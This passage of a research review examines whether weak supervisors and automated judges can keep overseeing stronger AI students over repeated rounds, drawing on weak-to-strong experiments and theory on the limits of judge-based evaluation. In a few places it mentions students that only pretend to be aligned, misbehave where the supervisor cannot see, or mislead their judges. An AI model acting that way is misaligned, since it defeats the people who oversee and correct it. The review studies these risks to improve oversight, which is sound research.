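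The results apply to squared error and to students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. Still, they suggest that developers could choose which evaluator to promote by training a student with each candidate and comparing the students on the anchor labels, rather than by comparing the candidates' own scores on those labels. This would be expensive with the largest models, but developers could try it on smaller ones first.

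### When the student copies the mistakes

All of these gains depend on the student not matching its weak labels too closely. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most proportional to the square root of their disagreement. A student that has unlimited weak labels and learns to match them perfectly therefore ends up with the same error as its supervisor, so more weak labels are not always better.

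Burns and colleagues saw copying long before that point. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first, then began to fall before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and, compared with training to the end, by about 15 points on language tasks. But the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against ground truth, so the result shows the harm from copying more than it offers a way to prevent it.

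Their most successful remedy on language tasks was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. For each example, the student learns to predict

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict

where the student's verdict is rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct, while the student leans towards correct. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.8. The student now learns to trust its own judgement on this example, although the supervisor's label still counts for something.

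With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, however, the method did slightly worse than plain training. It also relies on an assumption about what share of answers are correct. The researchers had balanced their datasets, so they set the rounding threshold to make half of the student's verdicts positive, but an evaluator facing new work would not know the right proportion. When the supervisor's verdict was written into the prompt, average PGR was only about 5%, even with the confidence loss.

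Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even without the confidence loss. This is encouraging, but it might not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not learned to imitate small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including what they get wrong. An automated evaluator might have the same problem if its students' training data contained many of its verdicts.

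### What a round needs, and what reinforcement learning changes

None of these experiments used a student that had gained the relevant ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Burns and colleagues expected that some superhuman abilities might come from such training and be harder to elicit, because the model's pretraining data would contain no examples of them. In this case, some conditions for a successful round look more fragile than others.

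**The student has to represent what the labels are about.** This could well be true for some abilities. A model that has learned by trial and error to write working programs probably represents a good deal about what makes a program work. It may not represent whether a program does what the user wanted if its reward never depended on that. The closest evidence comes from image recognition, where Burns and colleagues used the old image classifier AlexNet to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, a PGR of about 0.42. So weak labels can elicit an ability that a model's training never demonstrated, though this model had learned from images, not rewards.

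**The labels have to be informative about the cases that matter.** Lang and colleagues' theory requires the supervisor to be right more than half the time within each class. Reinforcement learning can lead a student to solutions unlike anything the supervisor has learned to judge, and the supervisor could do worse than chance on those solutions.

**The supervisor's mistakes have to be harder to learn than the truth.** This condition seems the most likely to fail, at least if the student was trained on rewards from the same evaluator that supervises it, or from one with similar weaknesses. The student would have been rewarded for outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepted, which would have given it a lot of practice at predicting the evaluator's mistakes. Rewards from a proof checker or a good set of tests avoid much of this problem, but an evaluator is least needed on tasks that have such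 checks.

**Training has to stop or be restrained before the student copies its supervisor's mistakes.** Developers can still stop early after reinforcement learning, but they need trusted labels to know when to stop. The confidence loss is riskier because it strengthens the student's existing predictions. If a flawed reward has made the student confidently wrong, the confidence loss would make those errors harder to fix, even with correct labels.

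## Do the gains last over many rounds?

After one successful round, developers have a better evaluator, but they also have a more capable student to train. The supervisor keeps pace only if each round narrows the gap between it and the student by about as much as the next student widens it.

### A simple model of the gap

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published study. It measures ability on a scale with no upper limit, like a chess rating, because accuracy stops at 100% and could hide a gap that keeps growing. It has three quantities:

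- g is the gap between a student's ceiling and its supervisor's ability.
- p is PGR, the share of that gap that the student closes.
- d is the rise in the ceiling from one student to the next.

After a round, the student is still (1 − p) × g points below its ceiling. It then supervises a student whose ceiling is d points higher, so

next gap = (1 − p) × g + d

Suppose each student closes half the gap to its ceiling (p = 0.5), each ceiling is 40 points higher than the last (d = 40), and the first gap is 40 points. The first student ends up 20 points short, so the second gap is 60. The next gaps are 70 and 75, and they approach 80, where each round closes 40 points and the next student adds 40. In general, the gap approaches d/p. If the supervisor never changed, the gap would be 40, 80, 120 and so on without limit.

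If p is constant, any value above zero keeps the gap from growing without limit, but a low value leaves the supervisor far behind. Burns and colleagues usually measured a PGR of around 0.1 on reward modelling. With p at that value and the same d, the gap would settle at 400 points, or ten generations of progress, and every student would finish training 360 points below its ceiling.

A supervisor that far behind would probably also give less useful labels, so p should fall as the gap grows. Suppose p = 0.6 − 0.002g, so that p is 0.52 at a gap of 40, 0.4 at a gap of 100, and zero at a gap of 300. The table shows the gap in selected rounds. Each case starts with a gap of one step.

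| Assumptions | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p fixed at 0.5, d = 40 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| p falls with the gap, d = 25 | 25 | 36 | 42 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| p falls with the gap, d = 40 | 40 | 59 | 71 | 78 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| p falls with the gap, d = 50 | 50 | 75 | 91 | 103 | 113 | 144 | 206 |

At d = 40 the gap settles at 100, but if it ever rises above 200, it keeps growing. The number of points closed in a round, p × g, peaks at 45 when the gap is 150 and falls below 40 once the gap passes 200, so each round then adds more points than the student closes. If one student's ceiling is more than 140 points above the last one's, instead of the usual 40, a gap that had settled at 100 passes 200 and keeps growing, even if every later step is 40.

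At d = 50 there is no stable gap, because the student can never close more than 45 points in a round. The gap grows by 25 points after the first round but by only about 5 after the tenth, so researchers who stopped then could easily conclude that the loop was stable. The growth then speeds up again, and by round 25 the supervisor's labels are useless. The chains of successively larger models that researchers have run, described below, have about four rounds at most.

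Smaller steps solve the problem in this model. Two rounds with d = 25 raise the ceiling by the same total as one round with d = 50, and the gap settles at 50. If ceilings rise by 50 points a year, the loop fails with one round a year and succeeds with two. To run two rounds, developers need a student of intermediate ability and enough time to finish both.

The model assumes that a student closes the same share of any shortfall, whatever caused it. Under that assumption, if p is 0.5, a 40-point fault in one supervisor shrinks to 5 points after three rounds. But students copy some mistakes in full. If each supervisor added 2 points of such mistakes, they would total 20 points after ten rounds, however high p was for everything else. The model also uses a single number for skill at doing tasks and skill at judging them, and it ignores the chance, which adds up over the rounds, that a student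 is only pretending to be aligned.

### Does PGR fall as the gap grows?

Experiments suggest that it does on some tasks. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the same student, Qwen-14B, with two different supervisors. One was GPT-2 and the other was Qwen-1.8B, which is much better. The tasks were SciQ, yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ), and questions that require common sense about everyday situations (CosmosQA). These are the results for plain fine-tuning, with gaps in percentage points of accuracy:

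| Task | Gap with GPT-2 | PGR with GPT-2 | Gap with Qwen-1.8B | PGR with Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 28.7 | 46% | 9.6 | 45% |
| BoolQ | 25.0 | 4% | 11.0 | 18% |
| CosmosQA | 22.6 | 21% | 10.6 | 21% |

On two of the tasks PGR hardly changed, although the gap shrank by more than half. On BoolQ it more than quadrupled. The paper's own method trains the student on its own answers to questions that it probably knows, and on adjusted weak labels for the rest. With this method, PGR was higher for the smaller gap on all three tasks, rising from 65% to 71%, from 15% to 41% and from 35% to 45%. (To learn which questions the student knows, the method needs correct labels from another dataset.)

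The source of the gap matters as well as its size. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, so a wider gap went with a lower PGR when the supervisor was weaker but a higher PGR when the student was stronger. Both models improve every round in the loop, so p might rise over time on tasks like these. On chess, where larger students recovered a smaller share, the better supervisor would raise p while the larger student would lower it.

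All these supervisors had learned from ground truth. After the first round of the loop, the supervisor has learned from weak labels instead, and we can measure the effect of that change only by testing a chain of models.

### Chains of models without outside help

The chess chain of Burns and colleagues is the best-known success. With the chain, accuracy kept rising as the students got larger, whereas it levelled off when they trained students directly on the smallest supervisors' labels.

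Chains gave no improvement on reward modelling, which is worse than the gap model predicts. If p is constant, an intermediate student always helps. Suppose the full gap is 80 points and p is 0.1. Direct training closes 8 points. An intermediate student with a ceiling 40 points above the supervisor would close 4 points, and the final student would close a tenth of the remaining 76, for a total of 11.6. The tests were preliminary and could have missed an improvement that small. Still, the result suggests that a supervisor trained on weak labels may be a worse teacher than its score implies, perhaps because its remaining mistakes are easy for students to copy.

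*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a chain with one intermediate model. The final student was always Mistral-7B, and the researchers tried every available model between it and each weak supervisor. The intermediate step improved the student's performance and consistently lowered its "deception score", which reflects misbehaviour in cases outside the supervisor's knowledge. The paper's explanation is that an intermediate model's knowledge covers some of the cases that the weak model's does not, so the student can misbehave unnoticed in fewer cases. It describes the improvement as partial.

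More recent chains have done worse. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tried to repeat the chess result with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and training moves the probabilities it gives to each next word towards the supervisor's. The researchers used reinforcement learning only on the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). That model then supervised a larger one, which supervised a still larger one, and so on up to 14 billion parameters. Some of the eight chains went through every intermediate size, and others skipped sizes.

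| Final student | Trained directly by the smallest model | Trained through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Every chain peaked below direct training, and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The losses are small, about one to three points, but consistent. Reinforcement learning on the large student itself did better than any version with a weak supervisor.

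The training method may be part of the reason. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a strong student learned to imitate a weaker supervisor through ordinary on-policy distillation. The student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 56.7% to about 50%, while the supervisor scored 51.3%. The student had picked up the limitations of a smaller model along with what the supervisor had learned from reinforcement learning. Repeating this process could pass on some of these limitations each time.

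Feng and colleagues address this by passing on only what the supervisor learned. They compare the small model before and after its reinforcement learning, and reward the student for choosing words that this training made more likely. With this method, the same student rose to 63.1%. They also trained one student on what two small models had learned, one after the other, and the gains accumulated. The first stage raised the student's score from 48.3% to 58.3%. The small model in the second stage scored 72.5%, higher than the student, so that stage was not really weak-to-strong. Both small models had learned from problems with checkable answers, and neither had learned from the student. The result shows that a student can absorb successive improvements, but it does not test a loop in which each student becomes the next supervisor.

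### When a chain looks successful but makes the student worse

PGR counts skill the student already had, so it can be positive even if training made the student worse. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue that the trained student should be compared with the student before it saw any weak labels.

One of their tasks was to teach a strong model to talk like a pirate without making its answers less accurate. The weak supervisors had the right style but often got facts wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, one of them answered in pirate style that it was John Wayne, when it was Paul Newman. In the chain, a weak model trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored the final student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style.

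The final student did well on style but poorly on content. With Llama-2-7B as the first supervisor, it scored 8.4 for style and only 3.8 for content on questions that test truthfulness. Across four weak supervisors and two sets of questions, content scores ranged from 2.9 to 7.0. The intermediate model reduced the damage somewhat compared with direct training, but Somerstep and colleagues judge that too much still reached the final student.

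Their own method did much better, with content scores between 7.1 and 8.3. It puts a few of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples. The strong model then writes new answers to the other questions and is trained on those answers. It can pick up the style from the examples while relying on its own knowledge for the facts. With Llama-2-7B, the method scored 8.0 for style and 7.3 for content on the same truthfulness questions.

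Alignment training is supposed to change how a model behaves without making it less capable, but students in this experiment lost knowledge they already had. This matters for the loop because a damaged student would supervise the next round. The gap model doesn't account for such losses, since its students can only gain from a round.

### A chain with filtered labels

The most impressive chain so far comes from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who used chess puzzles. They began with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and made each student the supervisor of a larger one until they reached Qwen3-14B. Before each student trained, a filter discarded the moves that were least likely to be correct. These are the percentages of test puzzles that the students solved:

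| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from Qwen3-0.6B, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from Qwen3-0.6B, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

For the largest student, the filter alone added 6.0 points and the chain then added another 4.1. The filtered chain's advantage over filtered direct training also grew along the chain, from 1.5 points to 2.1 to 4.1, as expected if gains compound. Without the filter, the chain added only 1.0 point for the largest student, which could be chance variation between training runs.

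The filter, which the paper calls a trust function, uses the supervisor's internal activity at the end of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. A model's internal activity often differs between right and wrong answers, even when the model sounds equally confident in both. The first supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet about 95% of the moves the filter kept were correct.

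The filter could do this because it had learned from puzzles with known solutions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on part of a large public collection of puzzles and applied it to a different part. They imply that they trained a new filter for each supervisor. They probably had to, because each filter takes one model's internal activity as input, and a larger model's activity has a different form. The first supervisor had also trained on 10,000 solved puzzles, because without them it rarely produced a legal move.

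So the filtered chain improved with outside help, receiving correct labels in every round for the same kind of task that the students were learning. The unfiltered chain is the better guide to what a loop can do alone, although it too began with a supervisor trained on solved puzzles. The unfiltered chain had little room to improve, however, because direct training had already brought the largest student to 38.1%, compared with 40.0% for ground truth (a PGR of 94%).

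Filtered weak labels did better than ground truth mostly because of which puzzles the filter chose. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, the largest student scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% it reached with the supervisor's moves. The ground-truth students had trained on unfiltered puzzles, so their score was not a true upper limit.

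The filter tended to select easier puzzles. This tendency did not explain the gain for the largest students, since a random selection of equally easy puzzles gave them no advantage. But it could be a problem for an evaluator, because a filter like this would discard many of the labels for the newest student's hardest outputs.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured how often the filter scored a correct move above an incorrect one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The filter was right 76% of the time with 100 labelled puzzles, 84% with 1,000, and 96% with 50,000. Collecting 1,000 trusted labels per round is practical for many tasks, if someone can still produce them.

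The labels also have to be for the right kind of task. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions scored 92% on others, but a filter trained on chess puzzles scored 56% on multiple-choice questions, which is close to guessing. The most relevant case for the loop is between these two, where people can label easier tasks but not the hard ones the student is learning. The researchers tried something similar in mathematics, training the filter on one set of problems and using it to select answers to a harder set. Depending on the supervisor, 68% to 73% of the selected answers were correct. That is probably far better than the supervisors' unfiltered answers to such problems, but well below the 95% on chess.

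### When an intermediate step helps

Many of the seemingly contradictory results from these chains fit the rule that an intermediate model helps when small steps work and large ones do not. This was the case on the chess puzzles of Burns and colleagues. On their language tasks, large steps already worked fairly well, so an intermediate model added little. The unfiltered chain with Qwen3 models also fits this rule. It gained 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student, where direct training had left the most room for improvement, and much less for the larger students. On reward modelling, even small steps worked badly, so taking several did not help.

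This is a problem for a loop that has to produce evaluators. Newer methods have raised PGR on chat preferences in single rounds and might also work in a chain, but none of the chains described here used them for that task.

The rule does not explain why chains of on-policy distillation did slightly worse than direct training. The intermediate models themselves seem to have hurt performance somewhat.

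### Other ways to repeat the loop

*Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025) automates the step of the loop that finds harder tasks, for models that judge video quality. After each round, the student becomes a supervisor, and the next round concentrates on pairs of videos that the student rates very differently but its old supervisor rates about equally, or the reverse. This finds difficult cases without human ranking, but it also finds cases where the student is wrong, and disagreement alone cannot show which model made the mistake.

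*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop with much smaller steps. The supervisor is a running average of the student's recent versions, so it improves a little with every update. In each round, the supervisor writes new problems, produces extra information that helps it grade the student's answers, and checks its own material for mistakes before the student trains on it. The averaging is a sensible precaution because a change must persist over many updates before it affects the supervisor much.

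In the gap model, d is zero here because the student is never replaced by a more capable one. With p at 0.5, the gap would shrink from 40 to 20 to 10, as the loop brought the student closer to what it could already do. The loop could be useful within a round, to get as much as possible out of a student before promoting it. But the supervisor and student have nearly the same parameters, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, and averaging does not remove mistakes that persist.

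### How large are real steps?

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR estimated that the length of task that models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model released six months after its predecessor could handle tasks about three times as long, and one released a year after could handle tasks about ten times as long. Individual releases do not follow the average closely. For the two Claude models that Cotra compared, the trend predicts that task length would grow by a factor of about 1.6, but the estimates grew by a factor of about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. If PGR falls as the gap between supervisor and student grows, an occasional big jump like this could matter more than the average rate.

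Even so, the doubling time is only a rough guide to d, partly because it depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At that rate, the length of task that models can complete would grow by a factor of about 4.1 in six months, rather than 3.2. The estimated length rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, which makes them a poor test of models that can complete longer tasks.

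We also have no way to convert task length into the units of the gap model. Tripling the length of the tasks a model can complete might raise its ceiling as a judge by a lot or hardly at all. The experimental chains don't help with the conversion, because their steps only increase model size within one family. Real generations also differ in training data, methods, and amount of reinforcement learning.

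Finally, d depends on how long a round takes, which developers can partly control. Testing a student thoroughly before promoting it takes time, during which other models keep improving. If the tests double the length of a round, they also roughly double the size of the next round's step, unless developers train an intermediate student.

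## Can an evaluator measure a student better than itself?

To run the loop, developers have to know how good each new student is and whether the evaluator can still judge it. They could measure both with trusted labels, but these are expensive. To use fewer, they could have the evaluator grade thousands of outputs and have people check a few hundred. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that this saves surprisingly few trusted labels if the student is better than the evaluator.

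### When the better student gets the lower score

In their set-up, each output has a true score, which is 1 if the output is correct (or safe, or better than a rival's) and 0 otherwise. It also has a proxy score, which is the verdict of a judge model on the same output, again 1 or 0. Developers want the student's average true score. If they average the proxy scores instead, the result is off by an amount called the judge bias:

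judge bias = share of outputs wrongly accepted − share of outputs wrongly rejected

An evaluator's bias usually depends on the student, so it can change how students rank. A constant bias would not, because it would move every score by the same amount. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and marks a student's answer as correct if it matches its own. Students A and B both get those 70 right, and of the other 30, A gets 10 right and B gets 20. The judge gives A 90 and B 80, even though B is more accurate, because A shares 20 of the judge's errors and B shares only 10.

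| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Student right, judge agrees | 70 | 70 |
| Student right, judge disagrees | 10 | 20 |
| Student wrong, judge agrees | 20 | 10 |
| True score | 80 | 90 |
| Score from the judge | 90 | 80 |

If a judge grades students against its own answers, and 70% of those answers are correct, a perfect student would score 70 and a student that copied the judge would score 100. The judge's verdicts are 70% accurate for both students, so measuring that accuracy would not reveal that it ranks them in the wrong order. Developers who chose the higher-scoring student as the next judge would be selecting for agreement with the old one.

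The reversal is complete here because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, and because both students are right wherever the judge is. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that real classifiers roughly meet the second condition, since better ones tend to get right nearly everything that worse ones do. When a question has more than two possible answers, the judge can be wrong and still correctly reject a different wrong answer. Llama-3 70B correctly answers 79% of the questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When it judged ten leading models on them, it scrambled their order badly but did not reverse it.

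An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, ranked models on the same questions almost perfectly. So the pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their number, just as it does when a supervisor trains a student. Developers who know nothing about the pattern have to assume the worst case. A judge that is right 85% of the time could score a student up to 15 points too high or too low, so two students' scores would have to differ by more than 30 points to show which student is better.

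### Correcting the judge with trusted labels

Developers can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. They have people label a random sample of the student's outputs, compare these labels with the judge's verdicts, and adjust the judge's overall average by the difference. In the example, the sample would show that the judge scores student B about 10 points too low and student A about 10 points too high. The corrected scores are 90 for B and 80 for A, which ranks them correctly. Developers need a separate sample for each student, because a correction measured on A would lower B's score, which is already too low.

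The correction is only as precise as the sample, which raises the question of what the judge adds. Let s be the true score, j the judge's verdict and n the number of trusted labels, and suppose the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. A general form of the correction is

estimate = average s in the sample − λ × (average j in the sample − average j overall)

If the judge gives the sample unusually high marks, the sample probably contains unusually good outputs, so the estimate should come down a little. The term in brackets averages out to zero over many samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any value of λ. (Setting λ to 1 gives the simple subtraction above.) The variance of the estimate is

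[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, j) + λ² Var(j)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(s, j) / Var(j). Substituting that value gives

Var(s) × (1 − r²) / n

where r is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's verdicts. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(s) / n. With it, n trusted labels are therefore as precise as n / (1 − r²) labels would be alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample and the method uses nothing except the scores.

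With an unlimited supply of the judge's verdicts, 1,000 labels are as useful as about 5,300 labels alone if r is 0.9, and about 1,333 if r is 0.5. In the example of students A and B, r is only about −0.17, so the verdicts add the equivalent of 29 labels to the 1,000.

### Why the saving is at most twofold

The main theorem applies to a judge whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the student's answers are. In that case r² cannot exceed one half, so combining the judge's verdicts with 1,000 trusted labels gives an estimate no more precise than 2,000 trusted labels would give alone.

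Suppose a student answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. The judge is most informative if it catches all 100 of the student's errors and its own 100 mistakes are all rejections of correct answers. Even then, half of its rejections are wrong. Here r² is 0.44, so 1,000 labels are as informative as 1,800 would be without the judge. That figure approaches its limit of 2,000 as both student and judge approach perfect accuracy.

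The same judge could also reach 90% agreement by accepting everything, and then it would add nothing. High agreement with trusted labels therefore does not guarantee that the judge reduces the number of those labels needed.

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot prompts with expert ratings, Dorner and colleagues found that even the best use of a model judge cut the number of labels needed by less than half, and often by much less, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but Llama-3.1-405B still could not halve the number of labels needed to evaluate the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old now, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

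### Can a judge be better at grading than at answering?

Grading is no easier than answering on yes/no questions, but it is easier on many other tasks. For example, a judge can spot a faulty step in a proof that it could not have written itself. The theorem compares the student's accuracy with the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, so the twofold limit does not apply to a judge that grades well enough.

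Dorner and colleagues extend the result to this case. Let b be the student's accuracy, and let ε be the judge's error rate in grading divided by the student's error rate in answering. If ε is 1 or less, and both student and judge are right at least half the time, the judge multiplies the value of the trusted labels by at most 2b/ε. If the judge makes more errors than the student, the limit is 2b.

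| Student's accuracy | Accuracy of judge's verdicts | Most that 1,000 trusted labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1,800 |
| 90% | 95% | 3,600 |
| 90% | 99% | 18,000 |
| 98% | 95% | 1,960 |
| 60% | 70% | 1,600 |

A judge that makes a tenth as many errors as the student could replace most human labelling. But the judge loses this advantage if the student improves and the judge does not. With a judge that is right 95% of the time, the limit falls from 3,600 to 1,960 as the student goes from 90% to 98%. Developers could switch to harder tasks, on which the student makes more mistakes, but the judge would have to grade those too. In the last row, the judge is clearly better than the student on a hard set of tasks and still saves less than half the labels.

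So easier grading helps a great deal, but only while the judge's error rate falls about as fast as the student's.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about measuring a student's average performance, not training the student. A judge that ranks two students in the wrong order might still train a good one if the judge's mistakes are hard for the student to learn. But the loop needs both training and measurement, because someone has to decide which student to promote.

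The theorem also assumes a fixed judge, so it does not cover one that developers improve with tools, further training or help from other models. Nor does it rule out gains from cleverer sampling. Dorner and colleagues tried handling each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, so that a judge could be useful in the subjects it knew best, but when a weaker model judged a stronger one, the saving stayed below twofold in every subject.

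A method can also beat the limit by accepting some bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled sample, which makes the estimate more stable when labels are scarce. Its best version had up to roughly 30% less mean squared error than the strongest alternative, which is about the improvement that 40% more labels would bring.

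### Checking that failures are rare

Before promoting a student, developers would want to know that it rarely misbehaves, and a judge's false alarms make this hard to show. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It would give a student with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 95% a score of 87%. An improvement of 45 points would look like 27. Developers who know the two error rates can undo the distortion:

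true accuracy = (judge's score − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1)

However, the formula works only if the error rates still hold for the outputs being judged. A new student may make mistakes that the judge has never seen, so developers have to measure the rates again.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. People label a small sample, the judge grades a large one, and the pass mark becomes stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

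Suppose the threshold is a 5% failure rate, and developers accept a 5% risk of passing a student that exceeds it. The judge grades 10,000 outputs. According to the labelled sample, it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs. If that sample contains 100 outputs, the student passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 8.4% of its outputs. Even a student that never failed would be flagged 10% of the time, so it could not pass.

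With 1,000 labels, the pass mark rises to 11.8%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 2.6%. If developers ignored the judge and used the labels directly, a student could pass with a failure rate of up to about 3.9%, so the judge makes the test worse. A judge that caught 95% of failures and falsely flagged only 1% of acceptable outputs would make the test slightly better, raising that limit to 4.3%. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even at a low false-alarm rate, so an evaluator may be good enough to train a student but useless for certifying it.

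### Mistakes that the judge and student share

Without trusted labels, developers might take agreement between evaluator and student as a sign that both are right. The strength of this evidence depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose each is right on 90% of a set of yes/no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the questions and are right on almost 99% of those. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are right on only 90%.

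In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when accuracy was controlled for. In weak-to-strong training, students gained more when they and their supervisors knew different things. Models' mistakes were also becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

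This is a particular problem for the loop. Its evaluator trained the student it is judging, and that student becomes the next evaluator, so their mistakes probably overlap more than those of two models built separately.

Self-preference, in which a model favors its own outputs, is the extreme case. Some of this preference is deserved, since a strong model's answers often are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to separate deserved from undeserved preference. Stronger models were better judges overall and gave fewer wrong answers. But when their own answers were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to prefer them.

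When trusted labels are scarce, developers still need to use some of them on cases where the evaluator and student agree. They would be tempted to label only disagreements, which settles disputes efficiently but can't reveal mistakes the two models share.

### How fast a judge goes out of date

A fixed judge can become less accurate as the models it judges improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. The judge saw two solutions from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a typical attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

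The researchers trained three judge models on the older models' solutions, each in three ways. All nine judges did worse on the newer models' solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer solutions did better on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and graded the older models nearly as well as the old judges did. For two of the three judge models, updating an existing judge with newer solutions worked about as well as training one on them from scratch.

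A loop might tolerate a loss of a few points per generation for a while, and retraining seems to repair much of it. But the retraining used problems with known answers, so this is evidence that trusted labels can keep a judge up to date, not that a judge can do so on its own. Judges also did worse on problems they had not seen in training in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points, and the loop would give its evaluator new problems in every round.

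The experiment probably also understates the difficulty because none of the newer models had trained against these judges. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, human evaluators lost far more accuracy once a model had learned from their approval. A student that tried to mislead its judge could reduce the judge's accuracy even further.

### Judging safety research

The loop's evaluator would also have to judge work that, unlike mathematics, has no right answers. Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, this includes research on alignment itself. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points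 and on which the researchers felt confident.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best available at general tasks. So there is no sign yet that this kind of judgement improves with general ability.

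The test is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had tried very hard. By their estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, while Fable used little computation and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The 77% is also a measure of agreement, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

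Models do much better when research has a measurable result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems and a limited computing budget. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the uncertainty range runs from slightly less than the expert used to under a quarter as much. The two tests differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast fits METR's finding that models are improving fastest on tasks a computer can check.

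### How anchor labels could reveal drift

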